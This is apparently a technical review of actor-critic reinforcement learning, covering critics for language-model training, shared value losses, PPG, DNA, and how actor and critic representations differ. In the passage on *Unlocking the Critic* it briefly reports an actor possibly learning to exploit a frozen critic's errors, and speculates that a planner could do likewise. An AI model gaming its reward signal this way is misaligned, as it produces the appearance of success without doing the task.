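Training starts with ρ = 0, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts ρ according to which mixture would have best predicted the returns. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and still did worse than it on Sudoku. These experiments had only two or three runs per method, and the methods with critics used more computation than GRPO.

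A small amount of bootstrapping also helped on one set of reasoning puzzles, where lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly increased the reward with both kinds of critic. For the longest responses, this reduces the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage to about 0.4, which is within the range of Wei and colleagues' lightly bootstrapped PPO. It is unclear why bootstrapping helped here but made almost no difference in the control tasks.

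A critic that depends on the answer can judge a half-finished Sudoku during training, when the solution is available. It would be of little use in a search, because an agent that already had the solution would not need to search for it.

### Critics that reason first

*Bringing Value Models Back* tries to make the critic more capable. An ordinary critic makes its prediction in one pass through the network, however hard the problem is. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions require more sequential steps than a network of fixed depth can perform in one pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning adds steps. The theory concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not prove that ordinary mathematics needs more than one pass.

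An experiment supports the idea, though. The researchers trained ordinary critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would solve a problem from a given point. They repeated the training ten times at each size. The larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and the results varied widely between repetitions. Critics that reasoned before predicting made smaller errors at every size, and the larger ones were more accurate.

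These generative critics write a short analysis of the unfinished solution and then score its chance of success from 0 to 10. Their prompt includes the actor's size and recent average reward, which helps because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. GPT-5, though much stronger than the actor, predicted the actor's success poorly without training. Its average squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

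For a planner, ranking matters more than the size of the error. Given several possible next steps, the critics picked the best one this often:

| Number of steps to choose from | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even after pretraining on observed returns, the ordinary critic identified the better of two steps only about 60% of the time, which is consistent with what VinePPO found. The generative critic was clearly better, but it still missed the best of eight steps two thirds of the time.

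The actor improved less than the critic. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with the ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. The much better critic therefore raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, similar to PPO's lead over GRPO at small batch sizes. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as with standard PPO.

### Is there already a value signal without a critic?

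One explanation for GRPO's success is that the actor's own training carries a signal similar to values, as Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. They focus on the value gradient, ∂V/∂s, which measures how the expected return would change if the state changed slightly. If every step of an episode were smooth, an algorithm could differentiate the return back through the whole episode. The derivative that reached each state would, on average, equal the value gradient there.

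A language model generates text by picking discrete tokens, so the process is not smooth. But its attention layers let later tokens draw on internal states at earlier ones. When GRPO makes a late token more or less likely, its gradient also flows back through attention to those earlier states. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that this backward flow approximates the value gradient, with an error that shrinks as the model becomes more certain about each token.

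In the small task, the REINFORCE updates average out to the slope of the start state's value, so in this sense any correct policy gradient contains a value gradient. The same algebra applies to the internal states of a language model, because a slight change to one changes the probabilities of later tokens. But the updates are correct only on average. A single update can be far from that average, and a critic reduces this noise.

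The argument about attention also has a gap. It traces the gradient between final-layer states at successive tokens, but in a standard transformer a token's final-layer state affects only the prediction of the next token. Later tokens attend only to states from earlier layers, so none of their gradient reaches the final-layer state through attention. The argument might work for an earlier layer, but the error bound would still be loosest where the model is most uncertain, which is often where a choice matters most.

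Asadulaev and colleagues trained 20 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, a setup they call "partially toy-like." The answer is a single token, so no credit has to pass from later tokens to earlier ones, and the experiments do not test credit assignment over time. Their formula combines the strength of the value signal with the room left for improvement, and its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. Adding each checkpoint's initial reward gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward. The formula may help to choose a checkpoint for training, but these results do not show that backpropagation can do a critic's job.

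In Wei and colleagues' results, adding a critic helped at small batch sizes, but GRPO caught up at large ones. This fits a more limited version of the hypothesis, in which the actor's gradient provides some of what a critic does but not all of it. Averaging over enough attempts seems to recover much of what the critic would have contributed. Like REINFORCE's returns, however, the gradient is available only after the attempt is over, and it gives a direction for changing the network rather than a score for comparing two unfinished solutions.

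### When attempts are expensive

A critic's worth depends on how many attempts go into each update, how long they are and how much they cost. For the terminal agents, PPO with a batch of 128 used 25,600 attempts over 200 updates, plus 16,000 to pretrain the critic, while GRPO needed 102,400 to reach a similar score. If each attempt also involves paid tools, human graders or a real robot, saving 60,800 of them could easily justify training a critic. If attempts are short and cheap, it makes more sense to use a large batch and leave the critic out.

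GRPO also has to wait for the slowest response in each group. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as groups grow, whereas a critic can provide a baseline for a single response.

A trained critic may also save work in later training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it and used its predictions as the only reward for further training. With the predictions converted to pass or fail, the actor did as well as one trained with the correct answers, and training took substantially less computation and memory. The critic was about as accurate on unfinished responses as on complete ones, so training didn't have to wait for every response to end. With the predictions used as a continuous reward, the actor at first did better than with ordinary PPO but later lost the gain, possibly because it learned to exploit the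 critic's errors. A planner looking for the highest score might do the same.

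## Value prediction as an extra loss on shared layers

So far, the critic has affected the actor only through its predictions, which served as a baseline or replaced later rewards. If the two share layers, training the critic also changes the actor's network. Many agents process the observation with a shared trunk and pass its features to two small output heads, one that gives the policy and one that predicts the return.

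A language model's critic is usually a separate network, so comparisons of PPO with GRPO provide little information about this effect. Most of the evidence comes from video games and board games.

### One loss for two heads

A network with a shared trunk usually minimizes a single loss with three terms:

L = L_policy + c_V · L_value − c_H · H(π)

L_policy is −Â · log π(a|s), or PPO's clipped version of it, and L_value is the critic's squared error. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 at 50/50 and 0.33 at 90/10. Subtracting a small multiple of the entropy from the loss keeps the policy random enough to explore. The designer chooses the weights c_V and c_H. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a 2016 algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel, uses a loss of this form.

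Each head learns only from its own part of the loss, but the trunk's weights φ receive the sum of all three gradients:

∇_φ L = ∇_φ L_policy + c_V · ∇_φ L_value − c_H · ∇_φ H(π)

The value loss also changes the actor's policy. Suppose the trunk produces a single feature h for the start state of the small task, with value 1. The value head multiplies h by 9, so the critic predicts 9. The policy head multiplies h by 0.5 to get θ, so the agent goes left with probability 0.622. The agent goes left and the TD target is 10, so the critic's prediction is too low by 1. With a step size of 0.01 and c_V = 1, the value term alone raises h by 0.01 × 1 × 9 = 0.09. That raises θ to 0.545 and the probability of going left to 0.633.

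The policy changed here because of the critic's error, not because left is the better action. If the policy head had multiplied h by −0.5, the same error would have made left less likely.

A single value update can therefore push the policy in an arbitrary direction. The benefit comes over many updates, as the trunk develops features that the policy head can use. For example, a maze's exit might open only if the agent holds a key, which appears as a small icon in the corner of the screen. At first, the trunk's features are almost the same with and without the icon, so the policy is almost the same too. Episodes in which the agent has the key end in reward more often, so the critic's predictions tend to be too low when the icon is present and too high when it is absent. Correcting these errors strengthens the trunk's response to the icon. The policy head can then learn to choose actions that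 lead to the exit when the agent has the key and to the key when it doesn't.

### A steadier training signal

The policy gradient alone could produce the same feature, but it is much noisier. It also disappears wherever the choice of action makes no difference, as at A and B in the small task, while the value term still trains the trunk on every visit.

Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, measured gradient noise on three Atari games, using agents with separate policy and value networks. At the end of training, the noise in the gradient from a single step was about 220 times as large as the average gradient for the policy and 17.5 times as large for the critic, a ratio of 12.6. Averaging over n steps divides the noise by √n, so the policy gradient needs about 12.6², or 159, times as many steps as the critic's to reach the same relative accuracy.

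This advantage depends on the agent receiving some reward. If it has never reached the exit, every return is zero, and the critic soon learns to predict zero everywhere. After that, the value term provides no further training signal to the shared layers.

### How the two losses interfere

One loss can dominate the trunk's updates just because its numbers are larger. In the example above, the value term moved h by 0.09. The policy term, with an advantage of 1, would have moved it by only 0.0019, about 48 times less. Dividing all rewards by 10, along with the critic's predictions and the weight in its head, shrinks the value gradient by a factor of 100 and the policy gradient by a factor of 10, so the ratio falls to about 5. The task is the same, but the mixture of the two signals in the trunk has changed. Designers therefore often rescale rewards so that returns have a variance of about 1,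 but they still have to choose c_V.

The two heads can also need different features. For example, a room with its exit on the left has the same value as its mirror image, so only the actor needs a feature that encodes which side the exit is on.

Noise is another source of interference. Aitchison and Sweetser trained networks to fit two curves, sin(5x) and cos(5x), from noisy samples. As they increased the noise on the first curve and kept the noise on the second fixed, a network with shared layers eventually got worse at the second curve too. Two separate networks with the same total number of parameters did not have this problem. Shallower networks did equally well with and without sharing. In an actor-critic network, the policy gradient is the noisy signal, so it can spoil features that the network would otherwise have learned well from the value loss.

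The policy and the critic also tolerate different amounts of data reuse. More passes over each batch of experience may improve the critic but change the policy too much based on old data. Training a shared network on the combined loss uses the same number of passes for both.

### Value replay and AlphaGo Zero

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) provided some of the early evidence that prediction losses help an actor. Its agent, UNREAL, was an A3C agent with three auxiliary losses on its shared layers. One of them, value replay, trained the critic's value output again on past experience. The agent stored its last 2,000 steps and replayed a 20-step sequence from them at each update. This loss had a weight of 1. The replayed sequences started at random points, so the same state's target could contain more or fewer real rewards before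 the critic's prediction was used for the rest.

Value replay could help the actor through better features or through more accurate advantages, and the experiments did not separate the two. UNREAL's second auxiliary loss is a cleaner test of features. The network learned to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, and the agent used this prediction only as a training loss. Half of the examples for this loss came from the rare moments with a reward, and this oversampling therefore did not bias the critic or the policy.

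The third loss made extra outputs learn how to change the pixels in different parts of the screen. With all three losses, the average score on 13 levels of a 3D game rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. The agent also matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps on average. Each loss improved the results on its own.

Not every prediction task helps. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues trained A3C to also reconstruct its input image, which sped up learning at first but lowered the final scores. They suspected that training focused too much on visual details irrelevant to reward. Value prediction avoids this problem because learning a detail reduces its loss only if that detail affects the return.

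In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate policy and value networks of earlier versions with a single network. DeepMind (2017) described this as a way to train and evaluate the program more efficiently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares four networks trained on the same fixed set of games with the same loss. The policy and value networks were either separate or combined, and used either an older or a newer type of layer. Combining them raised the program's Elo rating by about 600 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

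This is weaker evidence for better policy features than it looks. The value output also guided AlphaGo Zero's search, so a more accurate critic could improve play directly. A combined network also takes less computation per position, so the search could examine more positions in its five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that efficiency helped but thought the shared representation mattered more. The combined network had a lower value error but was slightly worse at predicting human professionals' moves. Predicting human moves is an imperfect measure of the policy, because AlphaGo Zero also did it less well than a network trained on human games, yet beat that network at Go.

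In AlphaGo Zero, the critic may have gained more from the shared layers than the actor did, which would reverse the usual argument about dense signals. The system trained its policy output to match the search's probabilities for all 362 possible moves, instead of using a noisy policy gradient. The policy loss was therefore a richer signal than the value loss, which used only the result of the game, and that result was the same for every position in it.

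Silver and colleagues weighted the two losses equally in self-play, where every result was +1 or −1. When they trained the same architecture on human games, they cut the weight of the value loss to 0.01 to keep the network from overfitting to the results.

### Phasic Policy Gradient

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPG, a method designed to keep the useful features without the interference. PPG has a policy network and a separate value network, the critic, which supplies the advantages. The policy network also has its own value head, but the method never uses that head's predictions. Training repeats the following cycle.

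1. The agent collects about 65,000 steps of experience, and the algorithm computes advantages and value targets with GAE.
2. The policy network makes one pass over this batch with PPO's objective and an entropy bonus. The value network makes one pass with the regression loss. The algorithm stores the states and value targets.
3. After 32 rounds of steps 1 and 2, the algorithm records the policy's current action probabilities in all the stored states.
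4. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network makes six passes over the stored data, training its own value head on the value targets. The value network also gets more training.

The loss for the policy network in step 4 is

L_joint = ½ (V_π(s) − y)² + β · KL(π_old, π)

V_π is the prediction from the policy network's value head and y is the stored target. The KL divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved from the recorded ones and is zero when the two match. The value error can therefore change the trunk, but any resulting change in the action probabilities adds to the loss. In the earlier example, h could still rise from 1 to 1.09, but the policy head's weight would tend to fall from 0.5 toward 0.459, which would keep θ at 0.5.

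Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. It learned from significantly less experience than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. Several variants help to explain why:

- Ordinary PPO needed a shared trunk to do well on these games, so features from the value loss were clearly useful to the actor.
- Moving the value network's extra training from step 4 to step 2 made PPG only slightly worse. This suggests that step 4 helps mainly by improving the policy network's features, not by making the critic more accurate.
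- A version with one network did almost as well as the version with two. It blocked the value gradient from reaching the trunk in step 2 and let it through in step 4, so PPG's extra parameters were not the main reason for its success.
- Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, which suggests that the KL penalty does not remove all the interference.

PPG also lets data reuse vary separately for the policy and value losses. PPO did best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, one pass was nearly always enough for the policy, while additional auxiliary passes helped up to about six. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that extra passes had helped PPO only because they improved the training of its critic.

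Sharing layers is often unnecessary when the input is a short list of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles. A network that receives images has to learn which visual features matter, so an extra training signal can help it more.

### Distilling the critic's predictions

Aitchison and Sweetser used their noise measurements to design DNA, a method that resembles PPG but does not store old data. They objected that PPG's stored targets estimate the values of up to 32 earlier policies, which may conflict with the value of the current one. In DNA, the policy network's value head instead learns to copy the value network's current predictions, a process called distillation, again with a KL penalty that discourages changes to the policy. These predictions contain much less noise than observed returns.

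Separate networks also allow separate settings. DNA used batches of 2,048 steps for each policy update and 512 for each value update. It computed advantages with λ = 0.8 and the critic's targets with λ = 0.95, much as Yuan and colleagues later gave language-model critics a higher λ than their actors. Aitchison and Sweetser removed these features one at a time and trained each version three times on five Atari games:

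| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| Without distillation | 226 |
| Same batch size (512) for all updates | 195 |
| Same λ (0.95) for actor and critic | 191 |
| Basic PPO with a shared network | 81 |

Without distillation, the actor and critic shared nothing, and the agent still scored 226, almost three times basic PPO's 81. Distilling features from the critic added about another 10%, a small difference for three runs. Basic PPO also had a smaller network, so the gap between 226 and 81 does not measure interference alone. A tuned PPO with as many parameters as DNA came closer, with a median score of 155% of the human level, compared with 207% for DNA, in a single run on each of 57 Atari games.

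Part of the benefit of distillation may come from giving the policy network any stable extra target, rather than from what the critic has learned about returns. In one run on three other games, Aitchison and Sweetser replaced the value predictions with a random projection to 16 numbers. The agent still did better than with no distillation, although value predictions worked best. Training the policy network to directly copy the value network's internal features made the agent worse.

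DNA seems to contradict PPG on data reuse, since it worked best with two passes for the policy and only one for the critic. But smaller batches mean more updates per pass. DNA made 32 value updates for every 16 policy updates, so its critic still got more of them. The tasks differ too. On Procgen, where levels vary widely and a large store of past experience is more useful, PPG had an average normalized score of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DNA and 0.49 for Aitchison and Sweetser's version of PPO. (Cobbe and colleagues' own PPO scored 0.58.)

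### Shared and separate networks in board games

A more recent experiment compares the architectures directly. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization*, trained agents to play two-player board games without any search during training. Their method, KLENT, has a policy head and a head that predicts Q for every move. It combines the two into an improved policy:

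π′(a|s) ∝ exp((Q(s, a) + β · log π(a|s)) / (α + β))

The agent samples its training moves from π′, and the policy head learns to match π′. The critic therefore helps choose moves during training, unlike the critics discussed so far. In the tests below, the agent used only the policy head.

Ota and colleagues compared three designs on a 9-by-9 Go board. The designs differed only in what the policy and the critic shared. The table shows how often each design beat a fixed opponent after a given number of simulated moves in training.

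| Design | 200 million | 400 million | 600 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 61% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Shared trunk, separate heads | 53% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Shared trunk, one shared head | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

With equal experience, the separate networks learned faster at first, but the shared trunk caught up by the end. Training two networks takes about twice as much computation, however. With equal computation, the shared trunk won 80% of its games and the separate networks won 61%. Later, the win rates were 89% and 85%.

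So sharing reduced the compute needed for training here, but there is no sign that it gave the actor better features. The separate networks had twice the capacity, which may have hidden a small benefit from sharing. The policy head also had a full set of target probabilities in every position, as in AlphaGo Zero, so it needed a second signal less than an actor trained on a noisy policy gradient would.

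The shared head failed completely. Ota and colleagues concluded that a single output is too restrictive for both quantities, and a possible reason follows from their theory. In games of limited length, KLENT's policy converges to one in which log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a)/α plus a constant. With their setting of α = 0.03, two moves whose values differ by 0.1 should have log-probabilities that differ by 3.3. If the same outputs serve directly as values and as log-probabilities, no weights can satisfy both losses. Separate heads avoid this problem because each can scale the same features differently.

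### After the value head is gone

Deleting the critic from a shared network after training removes few weights and does not undo the critic's effect on the shared layers. UNREAL's value head took 256 features as input, so it had 257 weights, including a constant, in a network of more than a million. In the small example, h would stay at 1.09 after the deletion, and the agent would still go left with probability 0.633.

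PPG shows that this effect doesn't require the algorithm to use the critic's output. The value head on PPG's policy network never supplies a baseline, a forecast or an advantage, but training it still helps the actor learn.

When the actor and critic are separate networks that exchange only advantages, the acting network never has to represent how much return to expect. With a shared trunk, the acting network has to produce features from which a small head can predict the return. In PPG, the policy and value heads are single linear layers that read the same features, so the policy head can use whatever the value head uses. However, a policy head that reads these features for the current state is not comparing possible futures, as search would. If training continues after someone deletes the value head, only the policy objective maintains the features, so any that the policy does not use may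 gradually disappear.

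## What actor and critic represent when they are separated

A shared trunk serves both heads, so its features don't show what each head needs on its own. One way to find out is to train the actor and critic as separate networks and compare what they learn. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, mainly on the Procgen games. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game, then measured what information the features contained at the end of training.

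### Four measures of information

Their measures use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. If a game has two equally common levels, one with a black background and one with a blue background, the background color gives one bit of information about the level.

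Let Z be the features a network computes from the current screen, and Z′ the features it computes one step later. Garcin and colleagues estimated four quantities, using 4,096 steps of play from each trained agent:

- Level identity, I(Z; L), is high if the features reveal which training level the agent is in.
- Value, I(Z; V), is high if the features predict the return that followed.
- Action, I((Z, Z′); A), is high if the features from two consecutive steps reveal which action the agent took between them.
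- Succession, I(Z; Z′), is high if it is easy to tell features from consecutive steps apart from features from unrelated steps.

With PPO, separating the networks changed these quantities as follows, relative to the shared trunk:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action | +23% | −48% |
| Succession | −96% | +324% |

The separate critic had about 1.7 times as much information about the level as the separate actor, roughly 100 times as much about succession, and less than half as much about the action. The smallest difference was in value, where the critic had about 3% more.

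Level identity matters because an actor that recognizes its training levels can memorize what to do in each one. Garcin and colleagues give an upper limit on how much this can hurt:

return on training levels − return on all levels ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / n)

Here Z is the actor's features, n is the number of training levels, and all values lie between −D/2 and D/2. Reducing the level information by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%. But this is only a limit, so an actor with more level information does not necessarily do worse on new levels.

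### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to explain why the two networks specialize. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It gets more reward for correct decisions than for mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Levels differ in the number, order and specifications of the parts.

Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and three parts remain. The ideal actor needs only two internal codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The ideal critic needs a code for each possible value. An agent that inspects perfectly will earn 3 from the three parts whether the current one is good or defective, so the critic's code depends only on how many parts are left.

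The critic's code is therefore not enough to choose the right action. If half the parts are defective, an agent that receives only this code can do no better than reject everything, which earns 1.5 on average instead of 3.

The example reproduces most of the measured pattern. The critic's code for three parts left is always followed by its code for two, so succession information is high. The order is the same whether the agent accepts or rejects, so the codes don't reveal the action. The actor's codes reveal the action exactly, but they give no information about the next code if defects occur at random. The critic's codes also help identify the level, since only some levels have many parts.

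The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the critic's loss dominates a shared network, the features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training. Garcin and colleagues argue that one set of features generally cannot be ideal for both, however well the losses are balanced.

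This depends on the paper's definition of "ideal", which requires as few distinct codes as possible. A shared network with enough capacity could record both the number of parts left and whether the current part is defective. But lack of capacity is probably not the main problem, because in the paper's experiments separate networks still did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters.

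### Why studies disagree about separation

Garcin and colleagues' result seems to contradict Cobbe and colleagues, who found that PPO needed a shared trunk to do well on the same games. The training schedules may explain some of the difference. Garcin and colleagues trained their shared network for three passes over each batch on both losses, but trained their separate networks for one pass for the actor and nine for the critic. Their comparison therefore tests separation together with a schedule that only separate networks can easily use.

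Separate networks can also perform badly. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games. Performance collapsed when the actor and critic had separate networks and the agent trained on the default eight parallel copies of the game. Running more copies prevented the collapse and improved the final scores. Each batch then includes a wider variety of situations, which may partly make up for the actor's network no longer receiving the critic's training signal.

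### Values that depend on the level

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) had already argued that predicting value takes more information than choosing an action. They compared two levels of the Procgen game Ninja whose opening screens have the same layout but different backgrounds. The best action on both screens is to move right, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening screens are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

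The layout doesn't show this difference, so a critic can predict it only by recognizing the level, for example by learning that black backgrounds go with higher values than blue ones. This works on the training levels but not on new ones. If the critic shares its features with the actor, the policy may come to depend on the background too.

A PPO agent trained on 200 levels fits this account. Its predicted value rose almost in a straight line during a Ninja level, as though the network had stored the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Across agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors did better on unseen levels. This correlation is only weak evidence that accurate values cause overfitting, because adding levels both makes values harder to predict and gives the actor more varied experience.

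Raileanu and Fergus proposed training the actor's network to predict advantages instead of values, and using a separate critic to calculate the advantages. An advantage compares actions within a state, so it should depend less than a value does on the level's length. Their method, DAAC, scored 162% of PPO's return on unseen levels, compared with 152% for PPG. PPG scored higher on the training levels, with 145% to DAAC's 131%. In a test on four games, DAAC's scores on unseen levels fell when the actor's network predicted values instead of advantages.

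DAAC's lead over PPG reversed in a stricter comparison. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the published DAAC results used different settings for different games. Using the same settings for all 16 games, they measured 137% for DAAC and 160% for PPG on unseen levels. Garcin and colleagues also found that adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference. The Ninja example still explains well why a critic needs level-specific features, but the evidence that predicting advantages solves the problem is mixed.

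### Critics that memorize

Even a critic with its own network can memorize. Moon and colleagues measured this with "stiffness", the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the value loss at two states. When stiffness is high, correcting the prediction for one state also tends to improve the other, but when it is low, the network is learning each state more or less separately.

Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on between 1 and 200 levels, keeping total experience the same. In most games, the critic's stiffness fell as the number of levels rose. They attribute this to each level supplying less data, which makes the critic rely more on memorizing that data.

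To discourage large value predictions, Moon and colleagues tried a lower discount factor for the critic and, separately, a penalty on the size of its outputs. Each raised PPG's scores by about 10 percentage points on both training and unseen levels. But the predictions stopped rising too early and stayed below the true values.

Delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG) avoids a permanent penalty. Like PPG, it uses a single shared network and alternates between two phases. While the policy is learning, a loss term discourages changes to the value predictions. The critic learns only in the occasional auxiliary phase, from a much larger store of data. Its predictions lag behind the improving policy, so they are too low early in training, but in most games they eventually reach the true values.

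DCPG scored 184% of PPO's return on unseen levels, compared with 160% for PPG, even though its lagging critic gives the actor less accurate advantages, which could slow learning. DCPG's critic was also stiffer than PPG's in 12 of the 16 games.

Moon and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from better features by adding a second critic with its own network, trained without the delay. The second critic supplied the advantages, while the delayed critic only shaped the actor's features. This version scored 174%, so better features seem to account for a little more than half of DCPG's lead over PPG.

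A critic therefore has to distinguish between levels while still learning from what they have in common. Liu and colleagues also found that giving the critic a label for each version of a task helped as long as the versions shared most of the critic's network. When they gave each of the walker's 100 terrains its own value network, the agent learned much more slowly.

### When learning values helps the actor

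Separate PPO networks did better without any value loss on the actor, so it is unclear why PPG and DCPG, which both train the actor's features to predict values, did better still. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, PPG and DCPG made four times as many of these value updates as PPO with a shared network.

Garcin and colleagues' explanation is that what matters is the kind of value information the actor learns. They divide it into two parts:

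I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

The term I(Z; V | L) measures the information the features carry about value once the level is known, such as how close the agent is to an enemy. This information can be useful on any level. The part in brackets is specific to the training levels, such as a link between black backgrounds and short episodes.

A large and varied batch makes the useful part easier to learn, because a rule that works on only a few levels fails on the rest of the batch. In these experiments, PPO learned values from batches of about 16,000 steps, while PPG's auxiliary phase used 32 times as many steps. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) had found that PPG's success depended on varied data and on the penalty that keeps the policy from changing in the auxiliary phase. It also found that heavy reuse of data and long gaps between auxiliary phases were not essential.

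Garcin and colleagues repeated part of that study while tracking what information the actor's features contained. With more value updates, the features contained more information about which level the actor was in. The actor's scores and the information about value in its features increased only when the updates used large, varied batches.

Other training objectives for the actor gave similar results:

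- Data augmentation, which alters the images the agent sees, improved PPO, PPG and DCPG, although it hardly changed the four measures.
- Predicting the game's dynamics improved PPG and DCPG, which train on large batches, but not PPO.
- MICo, which arranges features according to differences in value, generally lowered scores. It usually increased information about level identity, value and succession at the expense of information about the action.

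Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, and that it matters less whether this information concerns values, dynamics or something else.

However, how much level information an actor retains is a poor guide to performance on its own. PPG's separate actor retained about 76% of the level information available in its observations, compared with 52% for PPO's separate actor and 65% for PPO's shared trunk, yet it scored best of the three. PPG's shared version retained 70%, less than its separate actor, so the 20% reduction in the table applies to PPO and is not a general effect of separation.

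### The critic's influence on the data

The actor's 37% increase in value information is surprising because the separate PPO actor had no value loss. Objectives applied only to the critic also tended to change the actor's features in the same direction, though less strongly. The networks shared no weights and had separate optimizers, so the critic could affect the actor only through the advantages. That can be enough to change the data. In the small task, for example, a critic that overvalued B could move the actor toward B and away from A.

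Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, data-collection bias, the critic's estimates change the policy, which then leads the agent to screens that contain more information about value. The actor's network picks up more of this information without getting better at extracting it. In the second, knowledge transfer, training on the critic's advantages teaches the actor's network to extract more value information from the same screens.

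To distinguish the explanations, Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the features by the information in the observations:

C = I(Z; V) / I(O; V)

Here O is what the agent observes. If the observed screens contain 2 bits of information about value and the features retain 1.8, then C is 90%. Knowledge transfer should raise C. Data-collection bias should increase the information about value in the observations but leave C about the same.

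C was 89.3% for the shared network and 90.1% for the separate actor, a difference well within the margin of error. The observations themselves contained more information about value after separation, which is evidence of data-collection bias. The separate critic's C was 93.7%, so most of its 41% increase must also have come from the data.

The agent does not choose its levels, however, and the information about level identity in the observations hardly changed. The actor retained 52.3% of this information and the critic 88.4%, compared with 65.2% for the shared trunk. These differences in retention account for essentially all of the −20% and +35% in the table, so the two networks did extract different amounts of level information from their observations.

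Applying MICo to the critic usually increased the value information in the observations while making the agent worse. Better play therefore cannot be the whole explanation for more informative observations, although a better agent may see more informative screens because it gets further in a game, regardless of its critic.

The evidence against knowledge transfer is weaker than the evidence for data-collection bias. C was already near 90%, so it had little room to rise. The estimator also sometimes underestimates the information in images, so C had to be capped at 100%. And when MICo was applied to PPO's critic, the share of level information that the actor retained rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, a statistically significant change. A change in the data would not easily explain this increase, because the level information in the observations stayed about the same. Garcin and colleagues could not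 run the test on PPG or DCPG, which deliberately train the actor's features to predict values.

It is also unclear how the critic steers the policy toward data that suits the critic's objective, since the critic's loss does not reward this. These agents used GAE with λ = 0.95, so the critic served as both a baseline and a forecast, and the experiments did not separate the two roles.

The critic's influence was usually harmful, but the actor's training could sometimes offset it. With PPO on Procgen, adding advantage prediction to the actor made little difference, and adding MICo to the critic lowered scores. Using both raised scores sharply and reduced the value information in the observations.

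All of these agents learned on-policy, meaning from experience that the current or a very recent policy had collected. Most of the evidence comes from Procgen, with further tests on four simulated control tasks that had distracting background videos. Agents that learn from a long history of stored experience might show less of this effect, because a change in the policy would alter only a small part of their training data.

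### What the critic's features offer an evaluator

A separate critic learns much of what evaluation requires. Its features predict value slightly better than the actor's and contain far more information about which states tend to follow one another.

The critic's succession information describes what normally happens under the current policy. It doesn't show what a different action would lead to, so it isn't a world model. On the assembly line, for example, the critic's code for three parts left is followed by its code for two, whichever correct decision the agent makes. The separate critic also had only about half as much information about actions as the shared trunk, so a planner would probably have to get the consequences of each action from somewhere else.

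The critic's scores may also be less reliable on new levels, because some of its accuracy comes from recognizing the levels it trained on. At the start of an unfamiliar Ninja level, the screen does not show whether the goal is 24 or 50 steps away. A critic that had learned to associate black backgrounds with short levels would still give a higher score to a new level with a black background.

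## Adding search to a trained critic

After PPO training, developers usually keep the actor and discard the critic. They could instead use the critic as the evaluator in a planner by adding a model of what each action leads to and a rule for choosing among the results. The critic's weights would stay the same.

### Looking one step ahead

The simplest planner is one-step lookahead. For each available action, it predicts the next state and adds the critic's value for that state to the immediate reward. It then takes the action with the highest total.

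Suppose B in the small task now offers a choice between option C, worth 8, and option D, worth 18, and the policy takes C 90% of the time. B is still worth 9, since 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9. A is still worth 10, and a policy that goes left half the time still earns 9.5 on average.

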